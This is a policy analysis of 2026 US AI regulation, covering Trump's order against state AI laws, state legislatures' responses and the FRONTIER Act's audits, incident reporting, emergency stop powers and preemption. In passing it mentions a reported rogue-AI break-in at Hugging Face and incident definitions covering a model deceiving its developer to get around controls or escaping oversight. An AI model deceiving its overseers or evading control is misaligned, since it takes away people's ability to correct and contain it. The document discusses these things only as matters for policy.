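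The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with Trump's policy. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include at least the laws that made models alter truthful outputs and those that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. The frontier laws might have fallen into the second group because they make developers publish safety plans, but the department would have had to argue that this requirement violates free speech or some other right.

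Under Trump's order, states with laws on the list would also lose access, as far as federal law allowed, to money from the broadband program that Ted Cruz had tried to use in 2025. The program had about $20 billion for purposes other than building networks, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Agencies also had to work out whether they could require states receiving other grants to promise not to enforce their AI laws while the grants lasted. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for steering AI-related money away from states with burdensome rules, as *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) noted.

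The order makes exceptions for state laws on child safety, most state laws on data centers, and states' own purchase and use of AI. But these exceptions apply only to the law that Trump's advisers would propose to Congress, which became the March 2026 framework. The task force could still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department could still add one to its list.

The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, Levy reported, but this promise did not legally limit its powers. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The filing is hard to reconcile with the promise, because the ban protects people from fake nude pictures of themselves.

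### Why an order cannot preempt state law

Article VI gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties precedence over state law, but not executive orders. An executive order directs federal officials, and governors and state legislatures don't have to obey it. Mike Masnick made this point in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), criticizing early reports by several outlets that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. To override a state law, the administration would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already displaced it.

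One argument Trump suggested was that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts strike down some state laws on this ground, but they apply it narrowly. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to block a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. An AI developer challenging a state law would probably have to show more than that the law affects how it does business in other states.

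Federal agencies can also preempt state law with their own regulations, but only if Congress has given them the power. Cooper and colleagues recall that in 2016 an appeals court overturned an attempt by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws that restricted city-owned broadband networks. Trump told the FCC to consider a reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

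The threat to withhold broadband money had a similar weakness. Congress sets the main conditions for grants to states, and in 2025 the Senate had rejected Cruz's attempt to add one about AI. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to repeal the order, told a House hearing in June 2026 that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Agencies can set some terms of their own, but a state that lost money over its AI laws would have had good grounds to sue.

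### What the administration had enforced by June 2026

Most agencies missed their deadlines. The table draws mainly on Andy Jung's commentary of June 22 for the Washington Legal Foundation.

| Agency and task | Deadline | Status in late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: litigation task force | January 10 | Set up on January 9 |
| Commerce Department: list of onerous state laws | March 11 | Not published |
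| Commerce Department: notice on broadband money | March 11 | Not published |
| Federal Trade Commission: statement on state laws that alter truthful outputs | March 11 | Not published |
| FCC: inquiry into a federal reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due |

The administration did take part in one court case. On April 9 xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, arguing that an AI model is a protected form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the suit, alleging that two of the law's rules violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Justice Department, 2026). One required companies to prevent unintentional "disparate impact", which occurs when a system applies the same criteria to everyone but turns down, say, far more women than men. The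 other exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court ordered the pause three days later. The attorney general acted in response to xAI's suit, and the judge granted a joint request from xAI and the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The court had not decided whether the law was constitutional, and the pause was to last until 14 days after it ruled on a motion that xAI had not yet filed. Jung therefore overstates the result in counting it as the task force's first win.

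On June 14 Levy, writing for the Associated Press, reported that the White House had given no indication that it had enforced the order by challenging a state's AI law in court or withholding money. The Colorado case does not necessarily contradict this, because the Justice Department joined a suit that a company had already brought, and its press release mentioned neither the order nor the task force. By June Colorado had also repealed the law.

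The government had gone to court, although a reader of the AP story could easily have concluded otherwise. Proskauer describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. The department also accused Colorado of forcing AI models to "produce false results", the phrase Trump had used in December. The administration was pursuing the order's aims in court, even if it did not present the case as enforcement of the order.

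The department had practical reasons not to sue more states. As Jung points out, a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and the plaintiff has to prove that the law is invalid. In Colorado, the department could rely on a company that the law directly affected, but it would have a harder time in a case it brought alone.

The administration's handling of the broadband money is more ambiguous, because all the states were waiting for it, not only those with AI laws. In March the Commerce Department delayed its guidance on how they could spend the $20 billion. Arielle Roth, who runs the program, told the House hearing that the guidance would come "this summer" but that there was "no final decision" on whether to exclude states over their AI laws. At the end of September states were still waiting, and six senators pressed the department to release the guidance, as Keith reported in *Senators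 Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The delay left every state unsure whether an AI law would cost it money.

The Federal Trade Commission released a draft of its statement on July 1. The FTC (2026) argued that an AI company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly distorts a model's output for ideological reasons. It concluded that federal law would preempt a state law that conflicted with this rule, and gave Colorado's law as its example. Colorado had already repealed that law, as Tech Policy Press noted. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the commission could not preempt state laws that Congress had not displaced.

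The commission's argument concerns companies that distort outputs toward what the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) calls "undisclosed objectives", so a lender that adjusted its model to avoid discrimination could presumably obey both laws by telling its customers about the adjustment.

### Colorado's long retreat

Colorado's replacement of its 2024 AI law can look like the order's greatest success. Legislators introduced the new bill four days after the court paused the old law. The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 14.

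Suppose a retailer uses software to rank job applicants. The 2024 law would have required both the retailer and the software's developer to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the retailer to assess the software's risks. The new law, SB 189, instead requires the retailer to tell applicants that it uses the software. If the software materially influences a decision to reject someone, the retailer must explain the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can then correct false data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

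The developer must give the retailer documents describing the software's intended uses, its limitations and the kinds of data used to train it. The rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination laws, but only the attorney general can enforce SB 189. Until 2030, he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The duties begin on January 1, 2027.

The lawsuit probably affected the timing of this change more than the decision to make it. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the 2024 law, and he soon formed a group to revise it. He also supported the 2025 moratorium. By May 2026 legislators had spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). They also faced a June 30 deadline, when the law was due to take effect. Even its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader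 Robert Rodriguez, had come to think it "pretty aggressive", he said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

Federal pressure may still have strengthened the argument for a rewrite. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's preemption efforts among the concerns that led to the bipartisan committee behind SB 189. The new law dropped the general duty to prevent disparate impact, the main target of the Justice Department's complaint. That did not necessarily end the case, since the court's pause also covered any replacement law and xAI signaled that it would ask for a new injunction. In August the attorney general nevertheless proposed rules to carry out the new law, Proskauer reported.

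### Connecticut's rules on chatbots and hiring

Connecticut legislators added rules on companion chatbots, which maintain a relationship with a user. A company may let minors use one only if it has programmed the chatbot not to encourage self-destructive behavior and given parents tools to manage their child's use. Employers that use AI in hiring or managing people must tell workers and applicants when they are interacting with AI, according to Levy. Developers must also embed data in AI-generated or altered content so people can identify it.

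Connecticut was adding rules on AI in hiring while Colorado was cutting its rules back, but the two states ended up with similar requirements. Both require employers to disclose that they use AI, which costs less than proving that the AI is fair. Disclosure also protects people less, because an applicant who learns that software helped reject her may still have no way to find out whether it discriminates.

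### Florida and Utah hold back

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a Republican who had opposed the 2025 moratorium, proposed an AI "Bill of Rights". It would have let parents control their children's access to companion chatbots and required companies to tell consumers when they were talking to a machine. The Florida House refused to advance it. Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, argued that Trump clearly wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, Levy reported. DeSantis replied that the federal government was not acting.

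By blocking the bill, Perez gave Trump more than the order asked for. Child safety was one of the areas Trump wanted Congress to leave to the states, so his advisers could not have proposed preempting the chatbot part of the bill. Perez may also have had local reasons to block it, since he and DeSantis had fought over immigration and the state budget in 2025.

The Utah bill was closer to what the White House wanted to prevent. Legislators had modeled it on the frontier laws in California and New York, and none of the order's named exceptions clearly covered it. The White House opposed it in a one-sentence memo that gave legislators nothing to negotiate over, and the bill stalled. But Utah, like Connecticut, did require developers to embed data in digital content showing whether AI had created or altered it.

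### Chatbot laws and the number of bills

At least six states restricted chatbots between January and mid-June 2026: three run by Republicans (Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) and three run by Democrats (Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon). The details differ, but many states want to make chatbots identify themselves as AI, limit what chatbots may do with minors, give parents some control, and keep users' data private.

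States also introduced more AI bills than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy. She gave no total to compare with the more than a thousand that Cooper and colleagues counted by mid-August 2025. The increase is good evidence that the order did not discourage legislators from filing bills, but poor evidence that states were regulating much more. Most of the AI laws that states have passed put no duties on the companies that build or use AI, and instead do things like create study committees or set guidelines for schools, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

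### Why states acted

Congress' failure to act gave every state the same opportunity to legislate, so it cannot explain why Connecticut passed a chatbot law and Florida did not. But it weakened the argument for waiting, as DeSantis told Perez. In September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). That makes it unlikely that states were acting only to protect their own powers.

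Harm to children better explains which subjects legislators chose. A grieving parent can show a legislator the messages a chatbot sent to a child, while a rejected job applicant usually cannot see how software scored her. In 2026 Colorado restricted chatbots while weakening its rules on discrimination. Zweifel-Keegan reported that in October eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts over children's safety, alleging it had deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe. The states sued under general consumer laws, so their concern about children did not depend on having a law about AI. But such concern was not always enough to pass a bill, as happened in Florida.

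Public opinion probably helped the chatbot laws too, but there is little evidence that it decided any of these four cases. Parents in Florida presumably worry about chatbots as much as parents in Idaho do. Lopsided legislative votes are also a poor measure of public opinion. Colorado's 34 to 1 vote, for example, was for a weaker law and may reflect legislators' relief at settling a two-year argument more than what voters wanted.

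Support from both parties made bills easier to pass, especially in states where neither party could be accused of obstructing the other's program, but it was less decisive than it seems. In Florida, Republicans disagreed with each other, and the Republican who controlled the House's agenda won.

The clearest change over time was that state bills became narrower. In 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a broad bill on high-risk AI, and a sprawling Texas bill failed. Legislators elsewhere had used Colorado's 2024 law as a model, but no other state had enacted one like it by August 2025, according to Cooper and colleagues. Most of the 2026 laws deal with one product or require a particular disclosure. In June California legislators were advancing another narrow bill, which would stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers. Such bills burden fewer companies,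 so a governor worried about driving away business has less reason to veto them.

But a narrow bill could still fail if its opponents objected to all state regulation. DeSantis' chatbot rules were no broader in purpose than Connecticut's, and Utah's bill followed laws that two large states had already passed.

### Where White House pressure worked

The White House was most successful where a few Republican leaders could stop a bill by not acting on it. MultiState describes direct pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah as one of the administration's main tactics. A speaker can keep a bill off the floor without a majority, which spares his members from voting against a child safety measure. The same approach had little chance in Illinois because Democrats controlled the legislature and even most Republicans voted for the frontier bill.

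Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed their chatbot laws anyway, so party loyalty does not explain everything. The White House had said it would leave child protection alone, so it may not have tried to stop these states, and their legislators could reasonably believe they were not defying Trump. In Florida, Perez interpreted the president's wishes more broadly.

The threat to broadband money seems to have worked in Virginia, where MultiState reports that it influenced the Democratic-controlled legislature to hold back on AI bills. The Commerce Department never said which state laws it considered onerous. That may have made the threat more effective, because states could be sure of staying off its list only by passing nothing. Virginia's regular session also ends around March, so its legislators had to decide before the department's failure to publish the list made the threat less credible. Illinois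 legislators voted in late May, more than two months after the deadline for publishing it.

These methods worked much better for stopping bills than for removing laws. Colorado did repeal one, but its leaders had wanted to change it since 2024. California and New York showed no sign of wanting to change their frontier laws, and the administration could not make them repeal those laws with a memo or a phone call. Jung thinks the White House turned to Congress in March because only Congress can preempt state laws broadly. The White House needed Democratic votes there, which no Republican speaker could supply.

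## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks after releasing the Great American AI Act as a draft, the same six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a much shorter bill. It keeps the draft's main safety rules for frontier developers and makes several of them stricter. It would block state laws on only three subjects, whereas the June draft would have blocked state regulation of AI development in general. Bullock had suggested a trade of this kind in June, so the bill offers some evidence of whether preemption had kept the draft's critics from supporting it.

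The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in the week that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public. Erin Houchin called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the sponsors' announcement (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan suggested it could be the first in a series of escalating accidents (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). But the bill's text is dated July 22, so the sponsors had probably written most of it before they heard the news.

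### What the sponsors cut

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is 74 pages, down from 269 in the June draft. The sponsors removed the titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. They also removed two smaller items described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*: higher fines for financial fraud, and a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content. The study was one of the few parts of the draft that matched a request in the White House framework.

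The cuts made the bill easier to handle. The House referred it to two committees, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), while H.R. 8516 had gone to seven. But Ted Lieu had rejected the June draft because it left out too many issues, and the new bill leaves out more. Unions that wanted help for displaced workers would no longer get even a disclosure rule for layoffs.

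The sponsors also dropped the whistleblower clause, which Bullock had found too narrow, instead of widening it. An engineer who reported a danger would have to rely on state law for protection unless Congress passed Chuck Grassley's separate bill. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, because the new preemption clause covers reports by developers, not by their employees.

The sponsors also took CAISI out of the bill, along with its $100 million a year. The commerce secretary would instead appoint a new under secretary for AI security to write the rules and license the auditors. The bill authorizes no money for this office beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers. J.B. Branch had doubted that the government would have the staff to enforce the June draft, and his objection applies more strongly to a new, largely unfunded office.

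| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required | Above $500 million in revenue the previous year | Above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Check that the company follows its framework | Licensed auditor, every six months | Outside auditor, every year |
| Check that the safeguards are adequate | Same licensed auditor | Licensed auditor at least every six months, for the very largest developers only |
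| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting breaches of federal law | None |
| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |
| Federal power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |
| State laws blocked | Those "specifically regulating" AI development | Those on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
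| Expiry | Three years for the main duties and the block | None |

### Three sizes of developer

The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 computing operations for a frontier model but changes how it classifies developers. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, would have to publish a report when releasing one and tell the government about critical safety incidents. The June draft exempted companies with $50 million or less in revenue from both duties.

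A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Scott Franklin said in the announcement that tying the rules to R&D spending would let smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

The change would add requirements for some companies and remove them for others. A company that earned $200 million last year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years would not have had to publish a safety framework under the June draft, but would have to under the FRONTIER Act. A company that earned $600 million but spent only $800 million on AI over the same periods would have needed a framework and a licensed auditor under the June draft, and would need neither under the new bill. Spending is probably the better guide to which companies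 are building the most capable models, since a company can earn a lot from AI without training anything near the frontier.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees a loophole. A company counts as very large only if it meets both tests, so one that had spent far more than $10 billion but sold nothing would not qualify. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King argues that meeting either test should be enough. The middle tier has the same problem. A company with no revenue, such as the well-funded start-up Safe Superintelligence (the Canary Institute's example), would not have to publish a safety framework. It would have to report incidents, though, which it could have avoided under the June draft.

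The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. King objects that better algorithms may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation. He would let the under secretary lower the threshold too, or extend the act to models that score highly on tests of dangerous abilities.

### Audits and unfixed weaknesses

The FRONTIER Act splits the job that the June draft gave to a single licensed auditor. Large developers would hire an outside firm, which would not need a license, to check once a year that they were following their safety frameworks. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, including the rules that let a company forbid note-taking. The very largest developers would also need a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

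King compares this to marking an essay, where confirming that a student answered the question is much quicker than judging the argument. The split partly addresses NetChoice's complaint about intrusive audits because fewer companies would face the harder kind, but the biggest developers would face more auditing than before.

The bill also deals with the shortage of auditors. Very large developers would have a year to hire one, starting when the government first licensed an auditor with room for a client, so they could no longer break the law because no auditor was available. But the bill sets a 180-day deadline for writing the licensing rules and none for issuing a license, so a Commerce Department that disliked the system could delay it indefinitely by licensing no one.

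Bullock had also objected in June that a bad audit would have no clear consequences. Under the new bill, the licensed auditor would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do. The auditor would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The June draft would have kept individual reports secret, but the new bill would require the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. Federal or state officials could challenge redactions that hid too much.

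Publicity might work on companies that care about their reputations, but the bill still has no fine for leaving a weakness unfixed. It penalizes a company that refuses an auditor access or doesn't reply to one, and a company could reply that it planned to do very little. As in June, the government would have to write rules on when correction is mandatory, and those rules might not survive in court. The sponsors did remove the clause that might have stopped regulators from using audit reports against the company.

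King expects competition to produce good auditors, because no developer wants a firm with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers may also avoid strict auditors, and competition on speed and price would not prevent that. The threat of losing a license is a better safeguard. An auditor could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The exception is if the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which gives auditors a good reason to report problems in writing.

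### Incident reports

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York and Illinois, starting when they had good reason to believe one had happened. The definition now includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which the June draft omitted, and still covers loss of control even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had three days to report the Hugging Face break-in, and the under secretary could have ordered an extra assessment.

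The June draft's apparent drafting mistake on the most urgent incidents has survived, so the Commerce Department might still never hear about them.

### A power to stop models

The largest addition would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning if the danger left no time for it. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring ten years in prison.

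This partly addresses the complaint some groups made in June that the draft could not keep a dangerous product off the market. It covers only risks of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so it would not apply to a chatbot that harmed individual teenagers.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending." A secretary could argue that the risk is "present" as soon as the model exists, even if the catastrophe itself is years away. Courts might insist that "imminent" means more than that, but the definition doesn't support that reading.

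One clause of the bill fits the June export controls on Anthropic, which the sponsors seem to have had in mind. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to give reasons and notify Congress within three days. That would meet much of Bullock's objection to the way officials had treated Anthropic.

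The protection has two gaps. First, the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. The Commerce Department, which never officially explained the June controls, could use export controls again and cite a lesser danger, or give no reason and leave the developer to prove the motive. Second, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could last longer than the 18-day controls on Anthropic and end without a judge ever considering whether the evidence supported it.

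### A narrower preemption clause

Section 9 of the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reports. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the clause matches preemption to the functions the federal government would take over. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the sponsors want to displace.

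The other state laws that the June draft might have blocked would almost certainly survive. California could still make developers summarize their training data, because those summaries have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Texas could still ban the development of tools for making child sexual abuse material. An explicit exception protects laws on harm to minors, so a company could no longer challenge a chatbot law by arguing that compliance would require retraining its model.

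But the word "new" could cause as much trouble as "specifically regulating" did. It might mean obligations that states create after the Act passes, which is how King describes the clause. California could then keep enforcing SB 53, which the sponsors want to displace. Or "new" might mean obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could enforce an exact copy of the federal rules. The sponsors could resolve the ambiguity by deleting or defining the word.

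The clause on incident reports is also broader than its heading, which refers to frontier AI. It covers safety incidents involving any AI model and applies to every developer, however small. If a state required makers of diagnostic software to report dangerous errors to its health department, a company could argue that the Act blocks the requirement, even though its model is far too small for the federal reporting rule. The state could still require reports from hospitals that use the software.

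Section 9 limits state requirements for disclosure, outside checks and reporting, but contains no general ban on state safety rules. A state could apparently require developers to protect their model weights in a particular way, which the June draft would have forbidden. But it would have trouble checking compliance, because it could not require an audit or a public account of the developers' methods. A state also could not make developers get a certificate or other approval before releasing a model, if the purpose was to limit catastrophic risk.

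The block on state laws would begin as soon as the Act took effect, up to a year before the first federal safety frameworks were due. The June draft had the same gap. This time the block would be permanent, but the federal duties would be too, so Congress would not have to renew the safety rules after three years.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, warns that the act's preemption could outlast its disclosure rules. If a trade group persuaded a court that the rules violated free speech, the court could strike them down and leave the preemption in force. The worry is realistic because courts usually preserve the rest of a statute when they remove one part. Adding a sentence that ends the preemption if the disclosure rules are struck down would fix the problem.

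### Who changed position

King quotes two people who had criticized the June draft or its preemption. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, called the new bill "meaningfully better". Bullock, who had thought the draft would do more harm than good, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock's reversal is the stronger evidence, since he had said in advance what would change his mind and the bill included most of it. He praised the bill even though it lacked the whistleblower protection he wanted, which suggests that preemption had mattered more to him.

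The two Democrats who had been most cautious in June became more supportive. Scott Peters said he had supported the first draft to develop a better bill and that the process had worked. Suhas Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass in the current Congress.

In early September, LegiScan still listed only the bill's original six sponsors. Lieu had meanwhile put forward the AI Kill Switch Act, which would also let federal authorities halt AI models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news report republished by his office. The two camps of House Democrats now agreed that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but they were promoting separate bills.

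### Containment rules and the wait for a markup

On August 24, Subramanyam said he was trying to add explicit guidelines for containing AI systems to the bill, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He said the sponsors had assumed that outside auditors would check containment but had not spelled it out. The bill's list of topics for a safety framework doesn't mention isolating a model during tests. It also omits the risk, included in the June draft, that a model used only inside the company gets around human oversight. Licensed auditors would have to consider internal use, but only at the largest developers.

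Subramanyam also pressed for a markup in September. LegiScan's record from early that month shows no action after the referral on July 23. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Getting a bill through committee was only part of the problem, because House leaders decide which bills reach the floor.

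The FRONTIER Act's slow start is weak evidence against a narrower bargain, because Congress was in recess for much of the bill's first six weeks. The bill also had a lot of competition, as members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), the chance of passing an AI safety law before the election "may be remote", although interest in the subject was high. Josh Hawley, for example, was preparing a Senate investigation of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack.

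### Rival plans in the autumn

In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House preferred to let companies police themselves. On September 29, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. It committed participating companies to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

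The accord resembled the FRONTIER Act's audit system but had no licenses, fines or preemption. It gave Trump a visible response to a month of alarming news about AI, and it required no Democratic votes. For companies it was a poor substitute for a federal law, because it left every state law in place.

States were still adding to those laws, and each new one gave a state more to lose from a federal deal. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. As Lau and colleagues describe these systems, Section 9 might not block the systems themselves, but it would stop California from making developers use them to check for catastrophic risks.

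In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act before going to court. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

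Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company had called for narrow preemption in June but had trouble drafting it. It admitted that the bill's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The FRONTIER Act, the Senate negotiators' September draft and Anthropic's bill all combined some preemption of state law with a federal power to stop dangerous models. Neither the White House framework nor the Great American AI Act had included such a power in June. The debate had partly shifted from whether the federal government should be able to intervene to who should decide and how many state laws Congress should override in return.

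### What the election changes

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it has not passed expire then. The FRONTIER Act's six sponsors could reintroduce the same text, but it would get a new number and start again in committee. They would also need to rebuild their list of sponsors from the members still in the House.

The members elected in November will choose the Speaker, and the majority party will name the committee chairs, who decide whether an AI bill gets a markup. Whichever party wins, a preemption bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who preferred a voluntary accord to new regulation in September, can still veto it.
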